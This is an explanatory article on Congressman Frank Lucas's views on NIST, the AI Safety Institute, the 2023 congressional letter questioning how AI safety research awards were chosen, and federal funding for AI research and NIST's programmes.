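# Frank Lucas on NIST, the AI Safety Institute and federal AI research

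## Lucas, NIST and the case for voluntary AI standards, 2020–2023

Frank Lucas, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) in 2023 and 2024. He had been its senior Republican while Democrats controlled the House, and he became chair a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, as AI was growing from a specialist subject into one that most of Congress wanted a say in. His position hardly changed in those two years. He wanted the government to develop voluntary technical standards openly, with industry and universities, before it wrote binding rules, and he thought an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the right one to do it.

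The House Science Committee writes the laws that set up and steer the government's civilian science agencies, including NIST, NASA and the National Science Foundation. It oversees them through hearings, letters and demands for documents. It can authorise a programme, which provides a legal basis and usually a spending ceiling, but a different committee decides how much money the programme gets. It does not write most of the law that binds companies selling AI products. A chairman who dislikes a decision by an agency or the White House can make officials explain it and can introduce a bill, but he cannot reverse the decision.

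NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its scientists develop test methods, reference materials and technical standards, which companies adopt because they are useful or because a customer or regulator requires them. Because NIST cannot license products or fine companies, companies can more easily talk frankly to its staff about what goes wrong with their systems, but they can also ignore whatever it publishes.

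### The framework Congress ordered

Members of both parties on the House Science Committee developed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill. The Act set out a national strategy for AI research and standards and directed NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. Work on the framework began in July 2021, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and NIST published the first full version on 26 January 2023.

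Lucas cared at least as much about how NIST developed the framework as about the framework itself. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency began with a formal request for information, then published a concept paper and two drafts, took public comments on each, and held three workshops and many smaller meetings. Outsiders could read the proposed recommendations, object to them, and check whether the next draft had changed.

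The framework describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system (valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, and so on) and four functions for an organisation to carry out: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank that wants a model to screen loan applications would decide who is responsible for the model under "govern". Under "map", it would work out where the model fits in the lending process and whom it could hurt. It would test for errors and bias under "measure" and decide what to do about the results under "manage". NIST does not set an acceptable error rate and states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, so the bank decides how much risk to accept, subject to existing lending law.

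Lucas sent a recorded message to the launch of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The script appears in the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). In it, he credited NIST's "transparent, bottom-up approach" with making the voluntary practices useful to the people who would apply them, and thanked the agency for "continuing to be industry's laboratory". He was claiming both that open drafting produces guidance organisations can use and that they will use it without being required to. NIST's record of drafts and workshops is decent evidence for the first claim. There could be no evidence for the second on launch day, and Lucas said he looked forward to seeing the framework adopted.

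NIST also acknowledged that there was no agreement on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. A company could therefore follow all four functions in good faith and still have no accepted test to show that its system was safe.

The framework had supporters in both parties. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, called it the "gold standard". Technology companies also liked it, though they tend to favor voluntary guidance. Although the framework was developed from the bottom up, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency is now revising it.

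### The quarrel over the AI Bill of Rights

While NIST was still drafting, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It set out five protections that people should have: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to fall back on.

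Lucas and James Comer of Kentucky, the new Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the office's director, Arati Prabhakar, the following January. Their staffs had already spoken to the office by telephone in December, according to *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. MeriTalk reports that the letter went out on 20 January, but Edwards (2023), in *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*, gives the 19th. Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts* supports the earlier date, since it refers to a "Thursday letter" and the 19th was a Thursday. The accounts probably differ because the letter was dated the 19th but announced on the 20th, according to the House Science Committee's *Press Releases* page.

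The two chairmen accused the office of contradicting NIST "in numerous instances on fundamental issues", citing the definition of AI and the principles for trustworthy systems. OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards* (2023) quotes their worry that the Blueprint and the office's later public statements were sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy" to Americans and other countries.

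They attached 17 questions and asked for answers by 31 January. In several, they asked whether the office had coordinated with NIST, other agencies or the government's AI advisory committee, whom it had worked with, and whether it had gone through repeated rounds of consultation. In others, they asked what the office's policy goals were and whether it meant to promote the Blueprint as a model for federal, state and local governments.

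The committee's staff pressed the complaint about definitions hardest. Heather Vaughan, the committee's communications director, said in FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* that competing guidance would "muddy the waters" for those trying to follow it. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that can, for given objectives, produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The White House document defines an "automated system" (FedScoop misquoted the term as "autonomous systems") as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excludes passive infrastructure such as web hosting, and it has no entry for AI.

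FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin* made Prabhakar's reply public in August. It described the reply as a letter sent "a few months ago", which suggests she missed the deadline. "These documents are not contradictory," she wrote, saying that the Blueprint adopted no definition of AI and dealt with the broader class of automated systems. She added that both documents called for protecting intellectual property when outsiders get access to a system to evaluate it. At the framework's launch, her colleague Alondra Nelson had also called the two documents complementary and said that NIST had been "at the table" when the office wrote the Blueprint.

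Prabhakar was right about the definition. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) avoids defining AI on the grounds that definitions shift as the technology does and cruder tools can do the same harm. It instead uses a two-part test, covering anything that is an automated system and could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. A model that screens job applicants falls under both documents, while a song recommender is an AI system by NIST's definition but hardly affects anyone's rights. Although the documents differ in scope, it is hard to find an instruction in one that a company would break by obeying the other. NIST also published a draft *Crosswalk* that matched its characteristics to the Blueprint's, pairing "safe" with "safe and effective", which suggests the agency did not think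 the two clashed.

The chairmen had a stronger case on trustworthiness. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The White House office said that people should be able to opt out in favour of a human where appropriate, and that there should be no continuous surveillance in schools, workplaces or housing where it is likely to limit rights. A company could complete NIST's whole exercise, accept the remaining risk, and keep running a system that the White House office thought it should not run. This isn't a logical contradiction, but a compliance officer using both documents would notice the difference. An unnamed expert on AI regulation also told FedScoop that the Blueprint fails to separate those who create AI systems from those who deploy them. Its text does mostly address "designers, developers, and deployers" together, while NIST discusses how their views of risk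 differ.

They were also right about process. NIST had made its drafts public. The White House office had spent a year on panels, listening sessions, meetings and a request for information, but its own account of that year mentions no public draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained in October 2022 that the process was not driven by stakeholders and that the only formal request for information had been about biometrics. The Chamber had an interest in softer guidance, but anyone can verify the difference in how NIST and the White House office handled drafts.

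It is less clear how much this mattered in practice. The Blueprint opens with a disclaimer that it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy", so the case for treating it as a conflicting statement of that policy is weak. Nicole Foster, who handled AI policy for Amazon's cloud business, agreed that the documents were inconsistent but doubted that the consequences were large while both stayed voluntary. She said definitions start to matter when they carry legal requirements or liability. Lucas maintained his criticism after Prabhakar's reply came out, telling FedScoop that any discrepancy between NIST's guidance and other White House documents could confuse industry. This was a smaller claim than the one in the January letter.

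### Regulating uses or regulating development

On 22 June 2023 Lucas held the committee's first AI hearing of that Congress. Others in Washington were moving faster. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was pushing for a new regulatory framework and that senior White House officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week.

Lucas focused his opening statement on China. He argued that the country that led in commercial and military uses of AI would have a decisive advantage, and that the American lead was shrinking. He cited a Stanford ranking of universities by number of AI papers, in which nine of the top ten were Chinese and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. He said Beijing was pouring state money into chosen companies and the United States should not copy that. Instead, he said, Congress should invest, train workers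 and "establish proper safeguards without overregulation" (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The ranking is weak evidence of who leads, because it counts papers and leaves out company laboratories, where the strongest American models came from. Lucas did add that Chinese papers were drawing nearly the same share of citations as American ones. The larger problem is his inference that rivalry with China calls for light regulation, which several of his own witnesses did not draw. Dewey Murdick, who ran a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, said that China was tightly restricting large language models because its leaders feared what the models might say, and that fear of being overtaken should not deter Americans from overseeing their own industry. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, argued that the United States could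 lose its lead after a major AI accident, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, while government safety standards had helped American aviation and drug companies win customers' trust.

Lucas then asked Matheny what he thought of regulating AI use by use, rather than broadly restricting its development or deployment. Some people wanted to restrict whole categories of AI systems, but many agencies already had authority over particular uses. The Department of Transportation, for instance, can set benchmarks that a self-driving car must meet before it goes on the road.

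Matheny answered that with the most worrying systems, especially large foundation models (general-purpose models with many possible uses), "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". One department can judge a self-driving car, which has a single job, but no single agency is responsible for everything a large language model can do, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. He therefore wanted testing before deployment, including red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He suggested that the government could require such tests without a new regulator. It buys computing from the same cloud companies that AI developers rely on, so it could write into those contracts that models trained on that infrastructure must be tested. Earlier in the hearing he had proposed that companies report very large training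 runs, such as those above 10^26 computing operations.

This was a serious objection to Lucas's preferred approach, but he did not respond to it. Instead, he asked Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, how Congress could avoid passing regulations that stifle innovation. Delangue, unlike Matheny, recommended regulating final uses in specific sectors, as with software, and leaving the general technology alone. Both men had a point. Use-by-use rules work when someone can name the use, but nobody could do that for the systems that worried people most in 2023. Matheny's alternative also depended heavily on NIST, because someone had to work out how to test large models well. Matheny asked the committee to make sure that the agency had the resources for its part.

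The committee's top Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California, held views close to Lucas's. She thought AI regulation might be necessary but wanted to leave room for innovation, and she doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system.

By October Lucas had sharpened his criticism of the European Union, the Senate and the White House. In a statement for a joint hearing of two subcommittees, published by the House Science Committee, he called the EU's approach "particularly prescriptive". He accused senators of bypassing their own committees by meeting technology companies behind closed doors. He said the White House was issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" when it should have been building steadily on NIST's framework.

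"I'm not arguing that we shouldn't regulate the development of AI at all," Lucas said in October, but he wanted new requirements to come methodically and openly. This left room for regulating development, whereas in June he had presented regulating uses as the alternative to restricting development. He wanted the government to find out which tools and resources it needs before deciding what to require. He did not say how anyone would know when that first step was complete.

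### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned work to more than 40 federal entities, according to Goodloe (2023), a witness before the House Oversight Committee that December. She welcomed the order's promotion of NIST's framework, which gave Lucas some of what he wanted. The order gave NIST 270 days to write, among other things, a generative AI companion to the framework and guidelines for red teaming. It also went beyond voluntary guidance by requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Matheny had offered the committee in June.

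Vice President Kamala Harris and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November, two days after the order was signed. The institute would sit inside NIST, develop standards and tests for AI models, and help carry out the department's duties under the order. The order itself assigns NIST the guidelines and the testing work but does not mention an AI Safety Institute. People soon conflated the two, and a December 2023 release from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat on the committee, wrongly states that the order established the institute. The mistake is easy to make because the department presented the institute as created at the president's direction.

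The Commerce Department set up the institute by its own announcement rather than through the executive order, and that distinction has some legal weight. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to *United States of America*, a guide to AI rules by the law firm Hogan Lovells. An institute created by the order would have lost its legal basis that day, but this one continued, and later in 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. However, the department could also close the institute by announcement, and in November 2023 Congress had neither authorised it nor given it any money of its own. Within six weeks, Lucas and Lofgren wrote to NIST about how it planned to choose the outside researchers the institute would pay.

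## The December 2023 letter on NIST's AI safety research awards

On 14 December 2023, Lucas, Lofgren and four colleagues wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the outside research the AI Safety Institute planned to fund. They objected that NIST had not announced how it would choose the recipients. They also thought much AI safety research was poor and wanted NIST to hold recipients to ordinary scientific standards.

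Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter. According to Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, the four signers besides Lucas and Lofgren were the leaders of two subcommittees: Mike Collins of Georgia and Haley Stevens of Michigan for research and technology, and Jay Obernolte of California and Foushee for investigations and oversight. Foushee's release and Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* both name Lofgren before Lucas, so the letter was probably at least as much hers as his.

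The members praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI and recalled that their committee had supported it in the 2020 AI law and in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. They asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award and use the money, but did not ask it to halt the awards.

### Awards without an open competition

Congress decides by law who receives some federal grants. For competitive grants, the agency selects the winners and has more room to set conditions and criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*. An agency normally opens the competition with a public notice of how much money is available, who may apply and how reviewers will judge proposals.

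The members complained that NIST had not issued such a notice for its extramural research on AI safety (research that an agency pays outside organisations to do), announced a competition or posted any information about the awards. In a small field, the officials awarding money are likely to know the applicants. Without a notice, a university laboratory that could do the work better might never learn that the money was available.

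NIST had just used a much more open process to recruit members for a consortium to support the institute. On 2 November, the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice inviting any organisation that could contribute expertise, data, products or models to send a letter of interest. Applicants had to describe their role and what they would contribute. NIST listed nine tasks for the consortium, including developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, methods for red teaming and tools for authenticating digital content. It promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

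The comparison with the consortium helps the members' case less than it seems to. Organisations that joined had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together. The law behind these agreements lets the agency contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and it is easier to open a program to everyone when it pays no one. NIST also took complete applications first come, first served. That was reasonable for a consortium, but it would have been a bad way to choose which research to fund, because it would have given the members the openness they wanted without a judgment of scientific merit. They were in effect asking for a normal research competition, with a public notice and expert reviewers.

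Such a competition takes months. The executive order's deadline for NIST's main guidelines was late July 2024, which is probably the best excuse for going straight to organisations that could start at once. The members did not accept haste as a reason and wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", a phrase Lucas used again the following May, according to OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas cautions against rushing AI research* (2024). They added that developing new sets of tests for successive generations of large language models could take years.

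The members may well have been right that good tests take years, but President Biden had set the timetable, not Locascio. If they were right, NIST could not have met his deadline with tests they would respect, whichever researchers it paid and however it chose them.

### Research that is hard to check

The members wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after experts have criticised it. They said researchers did not agree on the field's scope, categories or definitions. They also objected to claims without evidence, results that outsiders could not reproduce, companies that kept their research secret, work that had not been peer reviewed, and evaluation methods that lacked construct validity.

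A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose NIST wants to know whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a contractor gives the chatbot 200 multiple-choice questions on virology. A high score shows that the chatbot can answer virology questions, but not that an amateur using it could keep a cell culture alive, which takes practice. A low score can also mislead, because the chatbot may have refused questions it could have answered, and a determined user might get it to answer them. Even if the contractor published every question and got the same score each time, NIST still wouldn't know whether the chatbot would help an amateur make the virus.

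A measurement agency is right to worry about this, and NIST did. In January it had acknowledged that there was no agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk. This is also a reason to fund research, because if good tests do not exist, someone has to pay to develop them, and NIST cannot require applicants to have them already. The members avoided this problem by asking NIST to apply the general scientific standards for federal research, without demanding any particular method.

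Peer review is a less dependable filter in AI than the letter implies. Researchers usually post papers online months before a conference or journal accepts them, and a company may have replaced a model by the time reviewers finish with a paper about it. NIST could have dealt with this by having its own experts review proposals and results, which would have been slower than trusting a contractor but much faster than waiting for journals.

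Data & Society, a non-profit that studies the social effects of technology, supported the criticism two months later in comments to NIST. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cites the letter to support the claim that AI safety methods, and claims about AI itself, are contested and "lack scientific validity". This is stronger than the members' wording, which criticized the field's habits but left room for good work within it. The group wanted NIST to build agreement on methods that were empirically sound and protected people's rights.

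### The works cited in the letter

Some of the letter's footnotes are weaker than the argument they support. The clearest mistake concerns *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. The members cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, as a refutation of *Sparks*, but it refutes a different claim.

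Schaeffer and colleagues examined the claim that language models acquire some abilities suddenly, once they reach a certain size. They argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers measure performance. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit arithmetic answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 in larger and larger models, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers therefore sees the ability appear suddenly, even though the share of correct digits improves steadily.

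They found the same pattern when they rescored results from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and they reported that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on a large public benchmark appeared under just two scoring methods. This is good evidence that some leaps are artefacts. But Bubeck and colleagues' claim was about how much one model could do, and a model can become very capable without any sudden jumps.

Lucas and Lofgren could have made a better criticism of *Sparks* by using the paper's own text to support their point about reproducibility. Bubeck and colleagues worked with an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use, so nobody else could repeat their experiments exactly. They relied heavily on striking examples, such as asking the model to draw a unicorn in computer code, and conceded that their approach was informal and might not meet rigorous scientific standards.

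The members' use of the *Statement on AI Risk* is unfair in a different way. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As the members pointed out, it contains no evidence, but nobody had offered it as research. It shows what the signatories believed. To show that the signatories' research was bad, the members would have had to examine that research. They would have had a stronger case if they had asked the company heads to publish whatever had persuaded them, since Congress was being asked to act on it.

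The third example came from RAND, which was reportedly in line for NIST's money. In October 2023 Christopher Mouton and two RAND colleagues published early results from a project on whether language models could help someone plan a large biological attack. The models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon, but they had offered guidance that could help with planning. Mouton and colleagues said it was still unclear whether this added anything to what people could already find online, so the report did not prove that chatbots made such attacks easier.

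RAND published the missing comparison in January 2024, about six weeks after the letter. Twelve main teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person to write a plan, and experts graded how likely each plan was to work. The plans written with a model did not score significantly better than those written without one.

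That was an experiment with a control group, much closer to what the members wanted than the October report. But it had only four teams in each condition, so a model would have had to help a great deal for the difference to stand out from the ordinary variation between teams. RAND also did not name the two models, which makes the work hard to reproduce, although there are obvious reasons to be careful about what to publish on this subject.

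The result is weak evidence about AI in 2026, because developers have since replaced the models that RAND tested. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, saying it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Laboratory evidence was less clear. In a randomised trial that summer by Active Site, a research group, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Those models are now old too. The concern is better founded than it was when Lucas and Lofgren wrote, but nobody has settled how much a current model helps a beginner in practice.

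### The reported award to RAND

VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* (March 2024) cited Politico's reporting that the dispute over transparency centred on a potential grant to RAND. The committee had not previously treated RAND as disreputable, and had heard from its chief executive, Matheny, in June 2023.

Critics worried that by funding RAND, a foundation with strong views on AI risk and its main donor, who owned part of an AI company, would gain influence over how the government tested AI. The foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, according to a September 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The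 Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and that the foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The funding alone does not show that RAND's work was biased. As the Washington Examiner points out about another recipient of the foundation's money, donors often support people who already agree with them. RAND also published its January 2024 result, which weakened the case that chatbots were already helping people plan biological attacks.

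RAND's part in the executive order is a better reason for concern. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help in drafting it, and that a RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. On either account, RAND had advised the White House on an order that created a lot of work for NIST, and NIST was reportedly thinking of paying RAND to do some of it. Other research groups would have had good reason to complain if RAND had got that money without competing. RAND might still have won a competition, since it had relevant staff and experience, but NIST would have had to explain its choice.

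Cruz is not a neutral source. Most of his letter concerns what he called the administration's censorship of social media, an accusation that Lucas and Lofgren had not made. He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies and listed Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, although Matheny had stepped down in December 2023.

Judging by Cruz's letter, RAND had probably not received the NIST award by July 2024, when his staff consulted the federal spending database. Cruz asked RAND to identify every federal grant and contract it had received since January 2021 relating to AI or misinformation. He cited two Department of Homeland Security awards by contract number, one of which RAND had won without competition, but none from NIST. An uncompeted NIST award would have suited his argument well, although his staff may have been searching only for work on misinformation.

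By that spring the dispute had extended to the institute's hiring. VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped pioneer training AI models with human feedback. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how to do the most good and whose members often prioritize preventing catastrophes. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom alleged that managers had rushed the hiring without telling staff.

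Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the order's tasks on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik thought the deadlines required NIST to hire quickly, but he sympathised with the scientists. NIST was used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, and nobody had much experience of evaluating hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

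### Buying tests from a contractor

The institute later arranged to pay for outside expertise in a different way. In October 2025, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it selected a Texas company to develop benchmarks for the capabilities and safety of advanced AI models in chemistry and biology. The company, Signature Science (2025), announced that CAISI would place orders under a basic ordering agreement with a ceiling of $3 million.

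Under federal purchasing rules, a basic ordering agreement sets the terms for later orders but is not itself a contract. The agency owes nothing until it places an order, so the $3 million is a spending limit. This arrangement suits some of what the members asked for in 2023. Grant recipients usually have a lot of freedom over what to study and how, but with an order, CAISI can specify the benchmark it needs and reject one that does not measure the right thing.

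Signature Science also offers what it calls human uplift studies, in which a scientist with little experience tries to do expert-level laboratory work with a model's help. These studies come much closer than a multiple-choice test to measuring whether a model would help an amateur, provided they include a comparison group working without the model. They are also slower and more expensive, and $3 million would not pay for many.

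The company did not explain in its announcement how CAISI had chosen it or whether anyone else had competed, information Lucas and Lofgren had wanted from NIST two years earlier. CAISI has good reason to keep some of the work private, because a published set of questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on the answers. It could still publish its reasons for choosing a contractor without revealing the questions.

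## NIST's workload and the money for federal AI research, 2023–2026

On 22 May 2024, five months after the letter about research awards, Lucas held a hearing on NIST's budget request for 2025. NIST had published the AI Safety Institute's vision paper the day before, and the executive order's main deadlines were two months away. Lucas praised the agency's AI work but thought it had too much to do. "While mighty, NIST is a small agency," he said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024), with resources "spread exceptionally thin". He worried that the order's tasks would distract NIST from its core programmes, and repeated that it should not rush the work.

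Most of those core programmes have little to do with AI. Locascio (2024) told the committee in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* that NIST's atomic clock provides the timestamps for electronic stock trades, its cryptography standards protect credit card numbers online, and its radiation laboratory helps ensure that the dose in every mammogram is accurate. Biden's order added to NIST's work after Congress had already made it responsible for $39 billion in semiconductor subsidies and $11 billion in semiconductor research, a responsibility Lofgren (2024) pointed out in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities for 2025*.

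Lucas asked Locascio how NIST was progressing with the order. According to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*, she replied that it was "on target to meet all" of the deadlines, and pointed to new publications on synthetic content and international standards. Her answer addressed timeliness, but not the quality of the guidance or what NIST had put aside to write it.

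In written follow-up questions, he asked why the vision paper had not come out sooner, even though he had just warned against rushing. NIST (2024) answered that the institute had only had a director since February and had needed the three months since then to hire staff, consult people and revise drafts. Lucas also asked NIST to explain the institute's "$50 million price tag". Questioning a budget request is a chairman's job, so this does not show that he opposed the money.

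The requested $50 million would have been an increase of $41.7 million. NIST planned to spend $40.1 million on the institute and the rest on AI work in its laboratories. The institute was about to pilot tests of the most advanced models before their release, and NIST wanted to turn the pilot into a dependable service. Locascio said the institute's work would be very hard without new money. Congress allowed NIST to spend only up to $10 million a year on the institute, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), in which a group of organisations asked for more.

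### Where the shortage came from

Lucas attributed the strain on NIST to new tasks from the White House, while Lofgren attributed it to cuts by Congress, for which she held the Republican majority responsible. She said NIST had taken a "devastating 10 percent cut" in fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, and that Congress seemed ready to cut it again. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reports that NIST had already frozen hiring and let students and postdoctoral researchers go. Locascio said the agency would have to consider reducing its workforce if the next cut went through.

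NIST's written answers mostly support Lofgren, although her 10% figure is for the agency's whole budget, not its research. Members of Congress often add earmarks to NIST's budget, which are funds for specific outside projects they have chosen. Excluding earmarks, NIST's main research account lost $33 million, or about 4%. Even that cut was hard to absorb, because Congress passed the budget so late in the year that NIST had already committed much of its money. It had to find savings in what remained, mainly grants, contracts and travel.

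NIST planned to take $12.3 million from grants and similar awards. It cancelled the tenth and final year of funding, worth $3.8 million, for a forensic science centre led by Iowa State University. It also fell behind on the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws that companies use to decide what to fix. By the hearing, the backlog was more than 6,000 flaws. NIST moved up to $8.5 million a year into clearing it, and paid for this by scaling back grants to universities, attendance at standards meetings and work on government identity cards.

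These are the core programmes Lucas was worried about, and they did suffer, but NIST attributed the cuts to its budget, not to the executive order. One detail partly supports his concern. In making the cuts, NIST protected areas that Congress had marked as priorities in its 2023 and 2024 spending instructions, including "critical and emerging technologies", a category that normally covers AI, so other work took more of the loss. However, Congress had set those priorities, and the institute's $10 million ceiling was less than a third of what the research account had lost.

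NIST's buildings were a much larger problem than AI, and their disrepair was unrelated to it. Lucas asked about them too, citing a National Academies estimate that NIST needed to spend $5 billion to $6.6 billion over 12 years on repairs and modernisation. About 63% of its research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition, and roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. The administration requested $311.5 million for facilities in 2025, including $178.3 million for the radiation building.

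In his opening statement and written questions, Lucas did not mention the 2024 cut, the part of the shortage that his party had the most power to fix. He had not written the cut, because NIST's budget is set by appropriators rather than his committee. Democrats also controlled the Senate and the White House when the 2024 budget passed, so House Republicans could not have imposed it alone. But Lucas was the House's senior Republican on science, and a hearing on NIST's budget was an obvious place to tell his party's appropriators that they were making the problem worse. Matheny had asked the committee a year earlier to make sure NIST had the resources for AI testing.

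### Public research and industrial policy

Lucas has supported federal spending on science. In April 2021, as the committee's senior Republican, he said Congress had created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, when Soviet communism threatened American leadership. He called it part of a strategy that also produced NASA, the Energy Department and the national laboratories. In June 2023, he made a similar argument for research spending, with China as the rival, but rejected Beijing's approach of subsidizing chosen companies.

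The 2020 AI law provided for AI research institutes, which the NSF funds mainly at universities, and any company can use what they publish. The Energy Department's supercomputers are also a public resource. Brian Babin of Texas, who succeeded Lucas as chairman in 2025, told a hearing in January 2026 that the department's laboratories had three of the world's fastest supercomputers and that the government could build on them to give researchers more computing power (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

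Semiconductors are a harder case for Lucas because the CHIPS and Science Act pays selected manufacturers to build factories in the United States, which looks a lot like industrial policy. Lucas told the May 2024 hearing that Congress had a responsibility to make the effort succeed, and he asked the administration not to burden it with regulations and long reviews. He could reasonably say that the country needed a secure supply of chips, but that is an argument for an exception, and Chinese officials could give the same reason for their own subsidies.

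### A shared computer for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) avoids most of this difficulty because it helps researchers rather than a favoured company. Training and testing large models takes more computing power than most universities can buy. NAIRR pools computing time, datasets, software and training. Researchers apply by describing their project, and successful applicants receive computing time or cloud credits instead of cash. The NSF launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024, according to Axios (2024).

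Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill to make NAIRR permanent, fears that without it advanced research will happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The December 2023 letter included a related complaint that outsiders could not reproduce companies' results. With NAIRR's help, a university group could rerun a published safety test on a model whose weights anyone can download. The group still could not examine a company's private model, and a small pilot cannot supply enough computing to train a competing one.

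The CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law. The committee, under Lucas, approved it and eight other AI bills on 11 September 2024, but that Congress ended without passing the act. Obernolte's new version, H.R. 2385, came before the committee in June 2026. Members added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another and approved the bill 29–0, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, MacKenzie welcomed the vote on behalf of an advocacy group that had endorsed the bill.

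It is unclear whether Lucas was one of the 29. The House Science Committee's summary of the meeting gives totals without names, and 35 members voted on some of the other bills, so at least six missed this vote. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the bill as passed by the full committee, so it still needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president. If they do not approve it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

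The parties largely agree on supporting NAIRR. Obernolte noted in January 2026 that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also backed continuing it. Paying for it is harder, since the Act would not guarantee NAIRR any money and most of the argument since 2025 has been about how far to cut the agency that runs it.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

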